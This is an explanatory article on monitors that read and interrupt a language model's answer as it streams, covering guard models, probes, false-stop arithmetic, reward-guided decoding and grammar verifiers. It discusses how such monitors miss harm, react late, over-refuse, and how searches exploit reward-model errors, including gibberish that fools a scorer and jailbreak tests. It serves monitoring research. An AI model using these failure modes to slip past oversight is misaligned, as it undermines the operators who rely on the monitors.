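# Monitors that can interrupt a language model while it is writing

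## How a language model writes and where it can be interrupted

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is usually a word or part of a word. Another process can therefore read the unfinished answer at any point. A monitor is any process that evaluates this unfinished answer. Many monitors only keep a record or alert a person, but the verdict of a monitor with interruption authority automatically changes, rewinds or stops the answer. Researchers have built such monitors to catch dangerous instructions, invented facts and faulty reasoning, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs them on its commercial models.

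### One token at a time

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. It is a short loop, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out in a survey of the field. The model takes in the user's prompt and the prefix, meaning the part of the answer written so far. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Then a rule picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can bring two different answers. The chosen token joins the prefix and the loop starts again, until it meets a stopping condition such as a length limit. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

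p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, and no step in the generation loop deletes anything. A model can write "no, that was wrong" and correct itself, but the mistake stays in the text, and every later token depends on both the mistake and the correction.

Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call this process irrevocable and say it causes small sampling errors to build up. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to revisit a short window of recent tokens and resample them based on what followed, and got relative gains of 5% to 10% on common benchmarks. Diffusion language models don't have this restriction, because they fill in a whole canvas of tokens over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that had to give its answer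 before its reasoning. It first favoured 9, which was wrong, and changed to 8 once the reasoning further down the canvas had formed. The model still sometimes settled on an answer too soon. With ordinary left-to-right models, any deletion has to come from outside the generation loop.

### Streaming and the price of a late verdict

This matters mainly because users often see the text before it is finished. Long answers take time, and most people would rather start reading than wait. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* describes the usual solution, in which the server sends the beginning of the answer while the model is still writing the rest. Once a token has reached the user's screen, deleting it on the server no longer helps. The guide warns that streaming makes moderation harder, since partial answers are harder to evaluate, and OpenAI's own moderation scores are available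 only once the output is complete.

An operator can check complete answers in two simple ways, and *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem with each. If the operator streams the answer and withdraws it when it fails a check at the end, the user has already read the harmful part. If the operator holds the answer back until the check is over, nothing leaks, but with a model that writes 50 tokens per second, the user waits 20 seconds before seeing any of a 1,000-token answer. OpenAI's guardrail software documentation, *Streaming vs Blocking*, leaves the choice to the developer. It recommends holding answers back ("blocking") where compliance is critical and streaming where the risk is low and speed matters, but warns that streaming may briefly show violating text.

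Holding back a text until it is finished is safer and makes the text easier to judge, but users have to wait, so companies have looked for ways to hold back less. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay streaming for a user who seems to be violating its policies, and if the additional checks fail, that user sees no tokens. Amazon's cloud service, by default, holds back one or more chunks at a time and checks them before release, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). A small buffer shortens the wait, but the monitor has to judge unfinished text.

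### What a monitor can do to an answer

A monitor's mildest intervention is to reweight the next token. The monitor raises or lowers the probabilities of the candidate tokens before the decoding rule picks one, so an unwanted word is less likely to appear. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, treats this as reward-guided decoding. A reward model, trained on human preferences to score answers, steers the choice of tokens without changing the writing model's parameters.

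A monitor can also reject a token, sentence or reasoning step that the model proposes, and the model then samples another. This works when the fault is visible in the proposal itself, but often a sentence is recognizable as a mistake only after the model writes the next one. Rollback handles that case by deleting the latest tokens and restoring the model to its state before them, preferably while the tokens are still in a buffer and the user hasn't seen them.

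Finally, a monitor can stop the response for good, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents for Claude. When classifiers detect a violation in the stream, the stream ends, and the developer receives the text written so far, a stop reason and a policy category such as cyber harm. The developer must then remove or rephrase the offending turn or clear the conversation, because further attempts in the same context bring further refusals. Anthropic distinguishes these stops from refusals that Claude writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text.

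A mistaken verdict does more harm when the monitor's intervention is stronger. A needless reweighting produces a slightly odd word, a needless rejection or rollback wastes some computation and time, and a needless stop loses the rest of the answer.

Whether a monitor has interruption authority also depends more on how it is installed than on the monitor itself. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) presents a monitor that only outputs a probability of harm. The application around it may end the stream, substitute a safe completion, or let the answer finish and send it for review. The monitor has interruption authority only under the first two settings, though its accuracy is the same under all three.

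### Where the monitor sits

The most direct way to judge a draft is to ask the model that is writing it. The software can pause generation, show the model its draft and ask a question about it, or it can ask the model to rate its work as it writes. Developers can also train the model to use a special token that means, for example, "discard the text so far". When the model emits that token, the decoding software carries out the instruction.

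A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to each prediction, without asking the model to judge the text. Since the network computes these numbers anyway, probes add little computation. *PGuard* (2026) scores the text up to the current token using activations from the same pass through the network that predicts the next one. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches about 15.6 million trainable parameters to a frozen model of roughly 8 billion and checks each token before release. It also chooses, for each token, which of the network's layers to read, because evidence of harm does not always appear at the same depth.

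A guard model is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It needs only the text, so it can monitor a model whose internals are inaccessible, but it must run its own computation for every check. A guard model can also be combined with a probe. *PGuard* uses a probe to score all traffic and sends only the flagged content to an external guard.

The name "self-monitor" fits the model questioned about its draft and the model that emits a special token, because the writing model itself produces the verdict. It does not fit a probe, which takes its reading from inside the model but does not rely on the model for the verdict. It fits a guard model even less. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens are a borderline case, since the model already computes them as it writes but they carry no explicit judgement. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec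 and colleagues, 2026) tested these probabilities as a warning sign on mathematics problems and compared them with an external model trained to judge steps of reasoning. With the monitor set to tolerate false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the external model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the writing model's own probabilities caught about half.

A language model asked to report its confidence as it writes can remain confident when it makes a mistake. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models solve mathematics problems and state after each step how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 faulty solutions. At that step, each model's average confidence in the solution so far was still between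 95.1% and 99.9%. This confidence fell by ten points or more on 8.7% of the Llama model's errors and on at most 1.6% of the errors in each of the other three.

Yet the same models could use a warning. When Theron inserted a confidence of 10% into the text at the faulty step, they repaired the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the inserted figure was 95%. The same warning after a correct step cut the rate of solved problems by up to 22.8 points. These models are small, with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters, and Theron did not train them for the task, so little can be concluded about what a large or specially trained model can do. The results are good evidence that a model may be able to repair an error without being able to notice it.

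### Counting the errors

A monitor can err by interrupting an acceptable answer (a false stop) or by letting a harmful one finish (missed harm). Schirmer and colleagues define the probability of each error for a monitor that acts on its first alarm. The monitor receives a safety score s_t at each step t and raises the alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold λ. The false-alarm risk is the probability that s_t < λ at one or more steps, given that the answer is safe. The missed-detection risk is the probability that this happens at no step, given that the answer is unsafe. Raising λ lowers the missed-detection risk but increases the false-alarm risk.

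Four summary measures recur in the experiments.

- Precision is the share of the monitor's stops that fall on harmful answers.
- Recall is the share of harmful answers that the monitor stops.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a poor value of either pulls it down.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

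(For telling wrong steps from sound ones at the same position in a solution, Theron's four models had AUCs between 0.500 and 0.561.)

Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a monitor stops 90 of them along with 99 (1%) of the acceptable ones. Recall is 90% and F1 is 0.62, but precision is only 48% (90/189), so more than half of the answers it stops are acceptable.

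All of these measures come from classifying finished text. Lenin and colleagues identify two more errors that arise when the text is unfinished. First, a monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed safe. Their example is an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. Second, a monitor can be right to stop an answer but do so only after the user has seen the harmful content. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both over-refusal of harmless answers and weakness against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to the monitor's lack of access to the tokens still to come.

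When a monitor in live use stops an answer that would have stayed safe, testers can't confirm the mistake because they never see how the answer would have continued. They have to run the monitor over answers that the model finished. Even then, whether an answer would have stayed safe after a given point is a matter of probability, because sampling can continue the same text in different ways.

A monitor's delay is measured from the onset, the point at which an answer first becomes unsafe. If an answer turns harmful at token 300 and the alarm comes at token 900, the alarm still counts as a success in recall, although the user may have read 600 tokens of harmful text. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, criticizes AUC for the same reason and measures how long detectors take to react after a model starts inventing facts. With thresholds that allowed an average of one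 false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens, the best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and they reacted 11 to 13 tokens after the onset in those they caught.

### Why repeated checks compound

One false alarm per 100 tokens may sound strict. For a monitor that can stop an answer it is hopelessly loose, and the reason is elementary probability. Let each check on an acceptable answer err with probability e. The check passes with probability 1 − e. If the checks are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the monitor stops the answer with probability

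1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

which is close to n × e as long as that product is small. At e = 0.01, an acceptable answer of 120 tokens, about the average length in Itkin's data, would meet a false stop 70% of the time. To bring the rate down to 1% per answer, Itkin calculates, the error rate per token must be near 0.0001. Longer answers demand more:

| Error rate per check | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
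|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A monitor that checks after every token and errs once in 100,000 checks still stops about one in a hundred acceptable 1,000-token answers. Whether test results show this depends on what the testers count. The evaluation of *SentGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks after each sentence, uses a strict count, in which one wrong flag on any prefix makes the whole answer a false stop. Its average false-stop rate by that count was 7.41%.

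The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because real checks are not independent. Two neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so a monitor that passes the first will usually pass the second. Itkin found strong correlation between successive scores, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that allow for dependence over time. If the scores were perfectly correlated, all the checks would err together or not at all, and the false-stop rate would be e. If every check has the same error rate, the true false-stop rate therefore lies between e and n × e, which is too wide a range to plan with for a long answer.

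Designers can check less often, as *PGuard* allows by reporting a score only once every few tokens, or require several flagged tokens before a stop. Both give harmful text more time to get out. Schirmer and colleagues instead set the threshold using whole answers. They run the monitor on a labelled collection and measure the share of acceptable answers it would have stopped at any point. They then choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps this share under a chosen limit, after a small correction for sample size. Correlation between tokens doesn't undermine the guarantee, since each answer counts once. But the guarantee holds only if the answers in use resemble those in the collection, which is hard to ensure when some users are actively looking for prompts that nobody has tried.

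It also covers only false alarms, not missed harmful cases. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues on harmful text, false alarms stayed within the limit on both datasets. The monitor caught close to 100% of harmful cases where its underlying classifier had been trained on similar data, but less than 80% on conversations for which the classifier had no special training.

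## Reward-guided search: scoring each possible next word

Reward-guided search uses a score to steer the choice of each token. It never interrupts the model, so it can't cause a false stop. Researchers developed it mainly to avoid retraining, since an operator who wants different behaviour only has to swap the scorer. But the scorer influences every token, including the first few, when there is hardly any answer to judge.

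### Adding a reward to the next token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, gave the idea a very simple form. (The name stands for "alignment as reward-guided search".) At each step the writing model proposes its k most probable next tokens. The software appends each candidate v to the prefix, sends the result to a reward model and computes

score(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w × r(prefix + v)

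where LM is the writing model's own score for the token, r is the reward and w is a weight. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest total. Another version samples among the k candidates. With w = 0, the greedy version is ordinary greedy decoding.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. With ten candidates per step and a weight of 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model was used to choose the words and to score the results, so some increase was to be expected. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the guided answers at least as good as the greedy ones on 64.33% of 300 prompts. Compared with answers from two common sampling methods, it rated the guided answers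 at least as good only 54% to 55% of the time.

Each new token requires k calls to the reward model. In a test with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and ten candidates, answers took 1.9 times as long to generate, and their reward was 6.8% higher. Switching ARGS on only after another monitor has raised an alarm can avoid most of these calls, as a later section describes.

Raising w helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the answers became less coherent and even the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours tokens that make the prefix look best now but may not lead to the best answer.

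### Scoring where the answer is heading

A value function is meant to solve that problem. It estimates the score that the finished answer will get, averaged over the ways in which the writing model might continue:

V(prefix) = E[ r(finished answer) | prefix ]

The value of a prefix is 0.5 if half of its possible continuations would score 1 and the other half 0, however good the prefix looks. If the reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability of reaching the correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution this way.

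Nobody can run every continuation, so developers train a network to estimate the average. The writing model finishes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from each prefix. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, then asked how best to use such a function. They wanted the next token to raise the expected value, but also wanted the new probabilities to stay close to the writing model's own. To measure the distance they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If β sets the importance of value relative to closeness, exactly one rule gives the best trade-off:

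new probability of v ∝ base probability of v × exp(β × V(prefix + v))

Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The writing model's favourite token is now the least likely of the three. A larger β takes this further:

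| β | Token A (value 0) | Token B (value 1) | Token C (value 2) | Average value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

Raising β from 2 to 5 increases the average value by a quarter and doubles the divergence. At β = 5, the software nearly always writes a token that the model would have chosen one time in ten. After a few dozen such choices, the model would almost never have produced the resulting text on its own. The text also becomes less fluent, because the base probabilities keep the sentences grammatical and on topic.

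A large β also magnifies mistakes in the values. If we add a fourth token that doesn't fit the sentence, with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the value function wrongly gives it a value of 8, its new probability is 12% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 2.

Many methods therefore consider only tokens to which the writing model already gives a fairly high probability. ARGS does this by limiting the choice to its k candidates. *SyRuP* (2026) also restricts the choice to likely tokens, and it uses a learned reward for each token to make models follow the developer's standing instructions more closely.

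### Choosing between blocks of text

Mudgal and colleagues also described a way to score less often. The writing model produces K alternative continuations, each M tokens long. The value function scores each continuation once, the software keeps the best one, and the process repeats from there. If M is the length of the whole answer, this becomes best-of-K, the common practice of writing K complete answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

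For an answer of 128 tokens, the work comes to:

| Method | Tokens generated | Scores computed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 128 | 0 |
| ARGS with 10 candidates per token | 128 | 1,280 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, 30 candidates each | 3,840 | 120 |
| Best of 30 complete answers | 3,840 | 30 |

Scoring in blocks shifts computation from the scorer to the writing model. It also allows streaming, since the user gets the first 32 tokens as soon as the software chooses them, whereas best-of-K releases nothing until all K answers are complete. Block search usually needs fewer candidates, too. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), a search with four candidates per 16-token block beat the best of 16 complete answers on worst-case reward.

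Every choice pulls the text further from what the writing model would have written. KL divergence measures this drift, and by the formula Mudgal and colleagues use, picking the best of K blocks adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K to it. With 30 candidates, that limit is 2.4 per block, or 9.7 over four blocks. They kept their own comparisons below a total of 10 because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward above that level.

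### Reward models misjudge unfinished answers

ARGS scores prefixes directly with a reward model. This avoids the work of training a value function, and good reward models are freely available. But reward models learn from pairs of finished answers. Training pushes the score at the last token of the better answer above the score at the last token of the worse one, and ignores the scores at all earlier positions. The model therefore scores a prefix much as if the answer had ended there.

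*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tracked these scores sentence by sentence. In an answer about estimating variance, the score dropped by 6.13 at a sentence that announced a formula, and rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the model began explaining the symbols. An answer that stopped at the announcement, which ended in a colon, would be incomplete, even though the sentence is a good lead-in to the formula.

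TreeBoN scored many answers to a single prompt at one third of their length and again at the end, and found barely any correlation between the two scores. Its search experiments are more convincing because they used 100 prompts, with three runs each. The method starts with 128 openings, keeps the best quarter, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this through four layers, generating as many tokens as best-of-128. This pruning gained almost nothing when an ordinary reward model chose which branches to keep. GPT-4 preferred the result to best-of-128 in 50.5% to 53.0% of comparisons, depending on the length of the answers.

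The same tree with a different score won 63.6% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 62.2% at 384, but only 51.3% at 768. This score compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give each token, one from before and one from after training on human preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). A token raises the text's score if the preference-trained version gives it a higher probability than the earlier version does.

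*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a larger test from Meta. Seven ordinary reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were given two answers to the same prompt, one of which was known to be better. They picked the better answer 84% to 94% of the time when they had the full text, but with only the first half of each answer they were right 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance.

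Nikulkov's second result shows that the first halves do contain information about which answer will be better, but ordinary training had not taught the models to use it. He trained the same models with two extra penalties, one for any gap between a prefix's score and the final score and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The largest model's accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss on finished answers. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved much less, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

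### Does it help to cut at the end of a thought?

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued instead that ordinary reward models can judge a prefix if it ends in the right place. Their method, CARDS, uses the writing model's uncertainty to choose that place. A model's predictions are usually less certain at the start of a phrase than in the middle, so CARDS ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token probabilities rises above a threshold, or when the segment reaches a set maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

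The reward model then scores the prefix with the new segment attached. The software accepts the segment if the score r reaches a target τ. If r is below τ, the software accepts the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/b), where b sets the tolerance. If the software rejects the segment, the writing model tries again. The target rises steadily during the answer because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

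On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that scores for these segments were nearly as accurate as scores for complete answers and correlated strongly with them. CARDS also cut decoding time by about 70% compared with earlier methods, because it discards short segments instead of whole answers and doesn't score every token. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also uses an entropy threshold to divide text into segments.

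Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with segments cut in this way and found a slightly better but still very weak correlation. They note that the CARDS experiments did not include answers longer than 128 tokens. When they gave both methods about the same number of tokens to generate, CARDS won 51.0% of comparisons with best-of-16 at a maximum length of 192 tokens and 49.7% at 384, while TreeBoN won 63.2% and 55.2%. Qiu and colleagues developed TreeBoN, and they ran CARDS with settings chosen for an older model.

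In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report much higher correlations without any special cuts. They divided 128-token answers to 50 prompts into four equal blocks and found that the correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The 0.97 is less impressive because three quarters of the answer has been written by then. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the prompts, whereas a search has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Nikulkov's test deserves more weight because it compares answers to the same prompt. An ordinary reward model may be good enough near the end of a short answer, but there is little reason to trust its scores for the opening of a long one.

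### Scores made for prefixes

Another solution is to train a reward model that scores tokens from the start. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, built one in the form of a second language model. The reward of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities that this second model assigns to its tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Training uses the usual pairs of finished answers and raises the sum of token scores for the preferred answer above the sum for the other. Because each answer's total is a sum over its tokens, the model also learns what each token contributes. A model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one reply to a question about dealing with people who disagree, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another reply.

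To write an answer, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token, with an exponent that sets the strength of the guidance. For each token, this takes one pass through each model, whereas ARGS calls the reward model k times. A 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a 70-billion-parameter writing model. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM clearly beats ARGS-style methods and matches fine-tuning with DPO.

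They also prove that a reward of this form can express any preference between complete answers that an ordinary reward model can. The proof doesn't guarantee that each step is right, because exact sampling would also have to account for how well the possible continuations of each token will score, and multiplying the next-token probabilities leaves that out.

Value functions estimate the continuations, but they can be unreliable on the prefixes that guidance produces. They normally learn from answers written by the unguided model, which would rarely have produced those prefixes. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by repeating the training. They sample four answers per prompt, train a value function on their scores, use it to guide the model to better answers, and train again on those.

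They tested this on dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter value function, using a block search that keeps several candidates at once. ARGS reached an average reward of 2.1, and two earlier value functions reached about 2.7. The new value function reached 2.8 after one round and 3.1 after two, and a third round added only 0.05. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the unguided model's in 77.52% of comparisons, against 72.45% for DPO, which needed twice the training computation. On summaries, the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3.

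Quamar and colleagues kept the same scorer but changed how the search divides its candidates among blocks. A block search with 30 candidates for each of four blocks generates 3,840 tokens. Their method generates the same number of tokens but divides the candidates unevenly, for example 64, 32, 16 and 8. Scores vary most between different openings (the variance drops by more than 75% by the fourth block), and the opening often determines whether the model refuses a harmful request. However, this means the search considers the most candidates at the opening, where its scores are least reliable.

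Across eight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the uneven search still usually beat best-of-30. On harmful questions, Mistral-7B's win rate against its own unguided answers was 90.7%, compared with 83.0% for best-of-30. On grade-school mathematics it was 77.2%, compared with 53.7%, but the judge, GPT-4.1, was told to strongly prefer longer solutions, so these are not rates of correct answers. Most of the gain came from searching in blocks. With the same 30 candidates for every block, Mistral-7B already reached 90.3% and 74.3%. The answers also stayed fluent. In a harmlessness test with DeepSeek-7B, their perplexity (a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text) fell from 37.8 to 10.7. A block search picks among passages that the writing model produced on its own, so it can't force in an odd word as a large β can.

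### When the search exploits mistakes in the score

Text can score highly because it is good or because the scorer is wrong. The more candidates a search tries, or the larger β is, the more often it will choose text that the scorer has overrated. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that searching for the highest reward alone can produce unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. To prevent this, it keeps the writing model's probabilities in the calculation.

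The summarisation tests by Liu and colleagues show the effect. As they strengthened the guidance, ARGS and the two earlier value functions began to lose reward once the per-token KL divergence passed 0.4. The search still found prefixes with higher scores, but the finished summaries scored lower on the reward model that the method was supposed to satisfy. With the retrained value function, reward kept rising up to a divergence of 0.8.

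Better prefix scores can't help if the reward for finished answers is wrong, and sometimes it is badly wrong. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports meaningless texts that scored above 30 with a reward model that gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.48. The same texts scored about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens, and the extreme reward appeared only in the last 256 tokens. These texts came from a deliberate attack, and a search limited to a model's plausible continuations is unlikely to find them. Still, testing a method with the same reward model that guided it proves little, so several of these experiments also use an outside judge.

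Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, because their method keeps to plausible continuations, it can't find a good answer entirely outside what the writing model tends to produce. If every candidate is harmful, a search that only ranks them will pick the least harmful one and continue. They tested guidance on 200 jailbreak prompts, using a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. The share of safe answers rose from 65.27% to 86.17%, which leaves about one answer in seven unsafe.

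## Verifiers that reject a partial answer

A process verifier can reject every candidate, unlike reward-guided search. It checks whether a partial answer can still lead to an acceptable one. If not, the software discards the latest token or goes back further. The check can be exact when a formal rule defines what is acceptable, as with computer code.

### A parser with a veto

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checks partial answers from models that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. At each step, the software adds each of the model's most probable next tokens to the query so far and runs the result through a parser, a program that checks code against the grammar of its language. If a token fails, the software sets its score to minus infinity, so the decoding procedure can't choose it. The checks cover spelling, grammar and whether each column belongs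 to a table in the query. In one case, a model wrote "cell_phone" for a column named "cell_number", and the parser blocked the wrong name before the query was finished.

Without the parser, 12% of the queries from a 3-billion-parameter model caused an error when run. With it, only 2% were unusable, because the search ended without finding a valid query. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 74.4% to 79.3%, and the average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Running the same checks only at the end of each query helped much less. Many of the valid queries were still wrong, since a parser can't check whether a query answers the question.

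The general rule, called masking, is to block any token that leaves no possible completion satisfying the constraint (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). Building a mask is difficult mostly because one of the model's tokens may cover half a keyword or several symbols at once.

### How masking changes the answer

A mask guarantees valid output but changes which valid outputs the model tends to produce. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with token A or token B, but only 1% of continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are. The mask allows both tokens, since each can lead to a valid answer, so half of all answers start with A and the mask then restricts them to the few valid continuations.

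Without a mask, the model could write complete answers and the software could keep only the valid ones. Valid answers starting with A would make up 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of everything the model writes, and those starting with B would make up 0.5. The share of A among the valid answers would be 0.005/0.505, or about 1%, so masking makes A about fifty times too common.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, derive the correction. The right probability for the next token v is

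p(v | prefix, valid) ∝ p(v | prefix) × P(valid | prefix + v)

The last factor is the chance that the model, without intervention, would finish with a valid answer. It is the value function from the previous section, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. A mask replaces this factor with 1 whenever it is above zero.

Computing the factor exactly is impractical, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate it from information that the parser already tracks. For each grammar, they trained it on 1,000 unmasked outputs labelled valid or invalid. On 14 small grammars, the simpler of their two main versions reduced the average KL divergence from the correct probabilities, from 0.165 to 0.038. It was also slightly faster than masking alone (2.5 seconds per output instead of 3.0), probably because it avoided openings that force long completions. Results improved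 on three of four SQL tasks and clearly worsened on the fourth. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the writing model with the mask on, using rewards for complete outputs.

### How much work a verifier saves

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyzed verifiers that reject partial answers in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their generator takes a prefix and returns a random next token. Their process verifier takes a prefix and returns 1 if at least one continuation would satisfy the constraint, and 0 otherwise. In tokenwise rejection sampling, the generator proposes a token and redraws it until the verifier accepts the extended prefix. They measured efficiency by the number of calls to the generator.

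The simplest result assumes a perfect verifier and a generator that writes D binary digits by tossing a fair coin. The only acceptable answer is all zeros. If the software checks only complete answers, it needs D × 2^D calls to the generator on average, because each attempt takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2^D. If the verifier checks after every digit, the software needs only 2D calls on average, because each position takes an average of two tries. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

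A verifier can even make an intractable task easy. In the knapsack problem, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Checking a selection takes only addition, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every list. With a perfect process verifier, the software can decide whether to include each number in turn and never reach a dead end. But the verifier has to compute whether the remaining numbers can complete the total, which is as hard as the original problem. The theorem counts only calls to the generator, so it leaves out the verifier's computation.

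Tokenwise rejection sampling distorts the output in the same way as a mask, because redrawing until a token passes gives each permitted token the same probability as masking. Botta and colleagues accept this distortion because someone who wants a proof or a working program needs only one good answer.

This definition of a verifier is too lenient for ordinary prose. Almost any harmless opening can still continue harmlessly, so a perfect verifier of this kind would reject nothing until the harmful words had appeared. To act earlier, a verifier has to estimate how likely a bad ending is, and its estimate can be wrong.

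### Erasing the last few tokens

Botta and colleagues also tested rollback, to correct mistakes made several tokens earlier. The software may delete the last B tokens, up to Q times per answer. It replaces the deleted tokens with the model's most probable ones, then resumes sampling. They chose the most probable tokens because the model makes more mistakes after unusual prefixes.

They first tested this on a small model trained to write strings of 32 correctly nested brackets. Most of the brackets in its training data were round, but the test openings contained many square ones. The verifier was a linear probe trained on fewer than 800 strings. On openings where the model had previously made a mistake, it completed 33% correctly without help. Allowing up to four deletions raised this to 52% when each deletion removed two tokens, and to 92% when each removed six.

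Those openings were chosen because they were hard. On 10,000 new ones, allowing up to four deletions of four tokens each reduced errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 with nucleus sampling, a common method that excludes the least likely tokens. Botta and colleagues examined 225 of the remaining errors and found that the software had used all its deletions in every case.

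They also had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They requested 800 test cases per run and counted how many were both correct and different from one another. With the best ordinary sampling method, 66.0% of the 800 met both conditions. Allowing up to four deletions of four tokens each raised this to 71.4%, with 3% more calls to the model. The standard errors were 4.2 and 1.1 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for functions with misleading names, such as a function called "add" that appends. For these, the scores were 60.6% without deletions and 71.0% with them, with standard errors of about 3 points.

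A perfect verifier, which can be written by hand for this task, scored 71.9%, so more accurate verdicts would hardly have helped. Caution about deleting text mattered more. The score was 71.4% when the software deleted text only if the probe's estimated chance of correctness was below 10%, and 67.6% when the threshold was 50%. A needless deletion uses up one of the four attempts and makes the model rewrite text that was fine.

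### When small errors add up

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) developed a deletion rule with provable effects. Their verifier estimates the value of each prefix. If the estimates were exact, multiplying each token's probability by the value of the resulting prefix would remove the distortion. But real verifiers learn these values from examples, and small errors can build up over a long answer, which Rohatgi and colleagues call error amplification.

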